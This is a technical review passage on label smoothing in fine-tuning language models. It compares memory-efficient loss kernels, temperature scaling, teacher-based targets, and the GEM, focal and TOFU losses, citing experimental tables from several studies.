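Label smoothing takes no extra compute or memory once the model is trained. During training, computing ordinary cross-entropy requires only the observed token's logit and the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The smoothing penalty, ε × (observed logit − average logit), also requires the plain sum of all the logits.

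A simple program stores every logit before it computes the loss. For 8,192 tokens of text and a vocabulary of 256,000, that is about 2.1 billion numbers, or 4,000 MB at two bytes each. The program also needs memory for intermediate results and gradients. Memory-saving programs instead compute the logits in small blocks, add each block's exponentials to a running total, and then discard the block.

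Some of these programs don't keep a running sum of the plain logits, so they cannot apply label smoothing. Huang and colleagues wrote a GPU program, called a kernel, that keeps both sums. They measured the memory and time needed to compute the loss and its gradients for 8,192 tokens, using the dimensions of Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Memory, no smoothing | Memory, smoothing | Time, no smoothing | Time, smoothing |
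|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 28,000 MB | 28,000 MB | 96.0 ms | 104.9 ms |
| Compiled PyTorch | 8,000 MB | 16,000 MB | 55.0 ms | 62.3 ms |
| Liger Kernels | 5,349 MB | 5,349 MB | 154.8 ms | 155.0 ms |
| Cut Cross-Entropy | 1,164 MB | not supported | 72.4 ms | not supported |
| Kernel from Huang and colleagues | 1,164 MB | 1,164 MB | 72.9 ms | 72.9 ms |

With label smoothing, the new kernel uses about 4% as much memory as standard PyTorch and 7% as much as compiled PyTorch, but it takes 10.6 milliseconds longer than the compiled version. The gradients alone occupy 1,161 MB, so memory use can hardly be reduced further.

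Smoothing does not raise peak memory in standard PyTorch, but it can for developers who would otherwise use Cut Cross-Entropy or compiled PyTorch. Even before the new kernel, they could have used Liger Kernels, which supported smoothing and used less memory than compiled PyTorch but ran more slowly. They could also process fewer tokens at a time, which proportionally reduces the memory needed for the logits.

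For many models, there is a simpler way to compute the smoothing penalty. Each logit is the dot product of the hidden vector and one token's output vector, so the average logit is the dot product of the hidden vector and the average output vector. A program can compute that average vector once per training step, then add the smoothing penalty to the ordinary loss from any memory-saving kernel. This method does not work for Gemma 2, because soft-capping changes each logit after the dot product.

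To save time, the new kernel skips blocks of very small gradients, as Cut Cross-Entropy does, which could change the effect of smoothing. This filter cuts the backward pass from 177 milliseconds to 49. With ε = 0.1 and 256,000 tokens, the upward push on a tail token is at most 0.0000004, so a filter applied to the smoothed gradient could remove most of that push. Training would still limit the observed token's probability. Huang and colleagues found no visible difference from standard PyTorch in the loss or gradient size when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Alpaca, but they did not compare the probabilities of tail tokens.

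### Use in practice

Label smoothing is easy to switch on in two widely used libraries. PyTorch's cross-entropy function and the standard trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library each have a smoothing setting, which defaults to zero (off).

In 2025, Huang and colleagues wrote that developers had not yet widely adopted smoothing in supervised fine-tuning. For their experiments, they modified open-instruct, a public set of training programs. No one appears to have counted how many open training recipes have used smoothing since then. In the 2026 experiments, Daras and colleagues and *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* both treat unsmoothed training as the standard method and smoothing as an alternative for comparison.

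Developers also smooth preference labels when they train reward models, which score responses for reinforcement learning. *GRAM* (2025) reports that its version of label smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on one test and from 82.1% to 83.6% on another. These gains provide little evidence about smoothing over a full vocabulary, because smoothing between two labels doesn't spread probability across many unsuitable tokens.

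## Comparisons with temperature scaling and other training losses

Like label smoothing, several other remedies for overconfidence and narrow output are easy to try. Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training. Other methods move some of the target probability to words that fit the context, or reduce an example's effect on training once the model has learned the recorded answer. Researchers have compared only some of these directly with label smoothing, mostly in image classifiers and translation models.

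### How temperature scaling works

After fine-tuning, a developer runs the model on held-out questions with known answers and finds the temperature T at which its confidence best matches its accuracy. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions with a confidence of 0.95 but gets only 80% of them right. The temperature that lowers 0.95 to 0.80 is

T = ln(0.95/0.05) / ln(0.80/0.20) = 2.94/1.39 ≈ 2.1.

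Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged, so greedy output and accuracy stay the same. The ranking of questions by confidence also stays the same when each question has two options, but it can shift slightly when there are more. Temperature scaling therefore largely avoids the damage that label smoothing did to this ranking in image classifiers.

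A developer can use the fitted temperature only to report confidence and keep sampling at the original temperature, which leaves the text and its diversity unchanged. Sampling at the higher fitted temperature makes responses more varied, but Li and colleagues point out that it also moves probability into the tail of unlikely tokens.

### Temperature scaling in fine-tuned language models

Wang and colleagues compared temperature scaling with their selective version of label smoothing, which softens the target only for examples the model has already learned. The table gives ECE for Llama 3 8B, trained and tested on the same task.

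| Task | Held-out questions | Ordinary targets | Temperature scaling | Selective smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| Winogrande, medium | 300 | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 |
| ARC-Challenge | 299 | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 |
| Winogrande, small | 80 | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 |

Temperature scaling removed only 12% to 25% of the error, compared with at least two-thirds in the older experiments by Müller and colleagues.

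The temperatures fitted in the newer study, by Wang and colleagues, were probably too low. A high enough temperature can bring average confidence down to any accuracy above chance, so a single temperature should remove most of the overconfidence on the task it is meant for. But when the study updated all of the model's parameters on ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling lowered ECE only from 0.298 to 0.286, with an accuracy of 66.8%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence fell only from about 97% to 95%.

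The results for Qwen2.5 7B are also inconsistent. On four of the five tasks, accuracy is 0.5 to 1.0 points higher with temperature scaling than without it. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, so the two sets of figures must come from different training runs or contain errors.

Using one temperature on several tasks is riskier. Wang and colleagues also applied each fitted temperature to tests outside the training data.

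| Training data | Test | Ordinary targets | Temperature scaling | Selective smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | 0.135 | 0.104 | 0.024 |
| OpenBookQA | MMLU psychology | 0.234 | 0.213 | 0.148 |
| HotpotQA | MMLU law | 0.288 | 0.214 | 0.151 |
| HotpotQA | OpenBookQA | 0.127 | 0.407 | 0.054 |
| MedMCQA | ARC-Challenge | 0.069 | 0.586 | 0.028 |

The temperature from OpenBookQA slightly improved calibration on all six other tests. The temperatures from HotpotQA and MedMCQA, where the model wrote out its answers, worsened calibration in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the last row, the model answered 73.6% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence could produce an ECE of at most 0.264. The ECE in that row is higher, so the temperature must have made the model severely underconfident. If the model was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 15%.

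A mismatch between confidence measures probably contributed. Wang and colleagues fitted these temperatures to the average confidence of whole written answers, but their multiple-choice measure uses only the first token. Developers who use temperature scaling should therefore fit T on the kind of question the system will answer, with the same confidence measure it will use.

This study gives no figures for smoothing applied to every example, so it does not settle how ordinary label smoothing compares with temperature scaling. Huang and colleagues' main experiments compare smoothing only with ordinary training.

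### Targets softened towards plausible words

A softened target can distribute the share ε according to the predictions of a second model, often called a teacher, rather than equally among all words. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "The student did well in ...", where the recorded next word is "physics" but "maths", "assignments" and "arts" would also fit.

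Suppose a teacher gives these four words probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, leaving 0.05 for the rest of the vocabulary. If ε = 0.1, the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens and each word is one token, the two kinds of target are as follows.

| Next word | Uniform target | Teacher-based target |
|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.900 | 0.940 |
| maths | 0.0000008 | 0.030 |
| assignments | 0.0000008 | 0.015 |
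| arts | 0.0000008 | 0.010 |
| all other tokens together | 0.100 | 0.005 |

The teacher-based target gives "maths" about 38,000 times as much probability as the uniform target. A model that matched the uniform target would pick a word outside these four in 10% of plain samples, compared with 0.5% for a model that matched the teacher-based target.

A direct comparison comes from translation. Baziotis, Haddow and Birch (2020), in *Language Model Prior for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models on fewer than 300,000 sentence pairs per language pair. They also trained a language model on three million sentences in the target language and used it as a prior, adding this penalty to the translation loss:

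λ × KL(p‖r),

where p is the translation model's distribution, r is the language model's, and λ = 0.5. Both distributions use a temperature of 2, which exposes more of the language model's less likely alternatives. The penalty discourages words that the language model considers unlikely. If r were uniform, the penalty would reduce to a confidence penalty, so the method is a closer relative of that than of label smoothing.

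The table gives BLEU scores, averaged over three training runs.

| Direction | Ordinary targets | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Language-model prior | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 26.9 | 28.4 | 30.2 | 30.3 |
| English–German | 25.6 | 27.3 | 29.1 | 29.7 |
| Turkish–English | 16.6 | 18.4 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| English–Turkish | 11.2 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.1 |

Label smoothing alone gave roughly half the gain of the prior. On the German–English test set, the model trained with the prior was more confident than the smoothed one, so a flatter distribution cannot explain its higher score. However, the prior added information from three million extra sentences that the smoothed model did not have. The comparison shows that informative alternatives to label smoothing can help, but not how much of the gain came from the shape of the target alone.

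The quality of the language model matters too. Baziotis and colleagues trained theirs without label smoothing, because smoothing would have made the probabilities it assigns to alternative tokens less informative. The dispute over distillation from smoothed teachers involves a similar concern. Training the language model on ten times as many sentences improved English–German translation further, to 29.8, but not German–English.

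### Smoothed distillation against hallucination

Nguyen and colleagues applied teacher-based targets to instruction tuning. They expected softer targets to reduce overconfidence and with it hallucination, which in their tests means adding claims to a summary that the source article does not support. They fine-tuned three smaller models on Dolly, a public instruction dataset, using a larger model from the same family as the teacher. Their loss adds α times the cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities to the ordinary loss. Apart from its overall scale, this is the same as training on a single target in which the teacher's share is

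ε = α / (1 + α).

An α of 0.1 therefore corresponds to ε = 0.09, close to the usual smoothing rate, and an α of 1 gives the teacher half the weight in the target. The next table shows how well the source articles supported the summaries on XSUM, a set of BBC news articles, as scored in percent by a separate classifier.

| Student | Teacher | Ordinary targets | Teacher's share 9% | Teacher's share 50% |
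|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | 73.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 79.2 | 79.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | 76.0 | 76.4 | 77.6 |

At the strength closest to ordinary label smoothing, the two newer models' scores barely changed. Larger teacher shares raised scores by one to two points, and Llama 2 reached 76.2 with a share of 91%. Standard deviations across learning rates and batch sizes were as high as 1.7 points, so the smaller differences could be noise. Llama 2 also trained on responses written by its teacher, which could explain part of its gain.

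A second detector, which uses the model's attention weights, gave conflicting results. With a teacher share of 50%, its score on XSUM rose from 71.6 to 73.6 for Qwen2.5 but fell from 91.2 to 89.6 for Llama 2. The evidence that distillation reduces hallucination is therefore modest. Distillation also requires running a much larger model to produce the targets.

Nguyen and colleagues compared distillation only with ordinary fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing distillation against uniform smoothing, and found that targets based on the original model did better than uniform ones.

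### GEM

GEM, the loss introduced by Li and colleagues, leaves the recorded answer as the target but changes how hard training pushes towards it. Their argument starts with four tokens that have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is the recorded one. Cross-entropy pushes the four logits by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Li and colleagues describe this as three transfers to the third token: 0.4 from the first, 0.3 from the second and 0.1 from the fourth. (Their printed equation sends the first transfer to the fourth token, which is a misprint.)

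They object that these transfers take probability even from sensible alternatives, such as "tea" in "I like coffee", and continue until none is left.

In its simplest form, GEM moves probability to the recorded token from only the most likely token, so the pushes in the example become −1, 0, +1 and 0. It stops once the recorded token is the most likely, which is enough for greedy decoding to produce the recorded answer.

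The experiments used a softer form. It replaces the model's probabilities in the gradient with a sharpened version,

s(v) = p(v)^(1/β) / Σ p(w)^(1/β),

so that the push on each logit is the target minus s. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary cross-entropy, and as β approaches 0, the loss approaches the simplest form. Li and colleagues used β = 0.7. The next table applies it to the "Name a fruit." example.

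| Word | Model's probability | Push, ordinary | Push, label smoothing (ε = 0.1) | Push, GEM (β = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.654 | +0.346 | +0.266 | +0.231 |
| pear | 0.241 | −0.241 | −0.221 | −0.184 |
| plum | 0.089 | −0.089 | −0.069 | −0.044 |
| of | 0.012 | −0.012 | +0.008 | −0.003 |
| seven | 0.004 | −0.004 | +0.016 | −0.001 |

GEM lowers "pear" and "plum" less than label smoothing does, and it never raises "of" or "seven". The table also shows that the stopping rule is no longer exact at β = 0.7, since training still raises "apple" even though it already leads.

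Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM's gradient equals β times the gradient of cross-entropy at temperature β. Dividing the logits by β gives cross-entropy a gradient of (s − q)/β, where s is the softmax of the divided logits and q is the target. Multiplying by β gives s − q, which is GEM's gradient. Using GEM with β = 0.7 therefore amounts to training at a temperature of 0.7 and then sampling at 1. The proof covers the basic loss. Li and colleagues added a nearly constant weighting function in their experiments, so the equivalence should hold approximately for their results.

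This makes GEM similar to temperature scaling. If training ran to completion, GEM would give the same result as ordinary training followed by sampling at a temperature of 1/0.7, or 1.43. For responses that are 60% "apple" and 40% "pear", this gives 57% and 43%. Other responses get no probability, whereas label smoothing would give them some. When there is only one recorded answer, the optimum gives it all the probability, as in ordinary training. In that case, GEM preserves alternatives only because fine-tuning stops early. Klypa and Cherednichenko note that early stopping also makes GEM's result differ from that of raising the temperature after training.

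Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. To test chat, they used a reward model to pick the best of 32 responses to each question, then measured the win rate of the chosen responses against GPT-4's answers. To test code, they used the programming test HumanEval.

| Measure | Ordinary loss | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Chat win rate, one response | 24.5% | 24.9% |
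| Chat win rate, best of 32 | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| Code, one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| Code, pass@100 | 75.5% | 82.5% |

The paper's introduction reports gains of 5 points in chat and 8 in code, but the detailed results give 3.1 and 7.0. The quality of single responses stayed the same, so the gains came from greater variety among the samples. Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-k and top-p limits, which would have removed nearly all of a uniform tail of unlikely tokens, so the extra variety must have come mostly from fairly likely ones. GEM also reduced forgetting, cutting the average drop in scores on six standard tests from 1.5 points to 0.3.

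### Focal loss and TOFU

Focal loss reduces the training push on tokens that the model already predicts well. It multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the recorded token and γ sets the strength. With a single recorded answer, the gradient equals the ordinary one multiplied by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ − 1) ln p.

With γ = 2, this factor is 1.22 at a probability of 0.1, 0.31 at 0.654 and 0.0003 at 0.99. Training on a token almost stops once the model has learned it, so rare patterns in the data have relatively more influence. The relative pushes on "pear" and "seven" are the same as in ordinary training.

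Klypa and Cherednichenko combined this factor with GEM's gradient in a loss they call TOFU, short for Tempered Focal. They tested it by training the six models from their diversity study on Alpaca. The table shows Self-BLEU (lower means more varied output) and quality (out of 5), averaged over the six models.

| Loss | Stories, Self-BLEU | Stories, quality | Small Prompts, Self-BLEU | Small Prompts, quality |
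|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 13.9 | 3.38 | 16.1 | 3.57 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 23.4 | 4.57 | 43.6 | 4.13 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 | 4.50 | 27.8 | 4.03 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.38 | 25.9 | 3.98 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.40 | 20.9 | 3.95 |

All three alternatives recovered much of the lost variety in wording while lowering quality by at most 0.2 points. TOFU also gave the most responses that differed in substance on NoveltyBench. A low Self-BLEU alone would not have been convincing, because another loss in the study, λ-PR, reduced Self-BLEU to about 4 on the stories but lowered quality to 2.8, below the level before tuning.

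In mathematics, models trained with TOFU solved more problems at least once than models given ordinary training in all nine pairings of model and test, but their average success rate was lower in eight of the nine. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, TOFU raised the share of problems solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0% and lowered the average success rate from 60.1% to 46.8%. TOFU is therefore better suited to systems that can check many attempts than to those that return only one. On GSM8K, GEM raised the average success rate of all three models, but they solved fewer problems at least once.

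### Where the freed probability goes

All of these methods give the target or top-ranked token less probability than ordinary training would. They differ in which tokens get the rest.

| Method | Where the freed probability goes | Direct comparison with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | The whole vocabulary, in equal shares | – |
| Temperature scaling | All other tokens, in the order the fine-tuned model already ranks them | Image classification and translation; only selective smoothing has figures in language models |
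| Language-model prior | Words that a separate language model considers likely | Translation, where the prior scored higher in all four directions |
| Smoothed distillation | The teacher's alternatives | None in the hallucination experiments |
| GEM, focal loss and TOFU | The pretrained model's own alternatives, because training takes less from them | None in the main experiments |

Neither Li and colleagues nor Klypa and Cherednichenko tested label smoothing, so the view that GEM, focal loss and TOFU preserve useful diversity better than label smoothing is inferred from the losses' gradients and from separate experiments. Testing it would require fine-tuning the same model with each loss and comparing the variety and quality of the responses under the same sampler.
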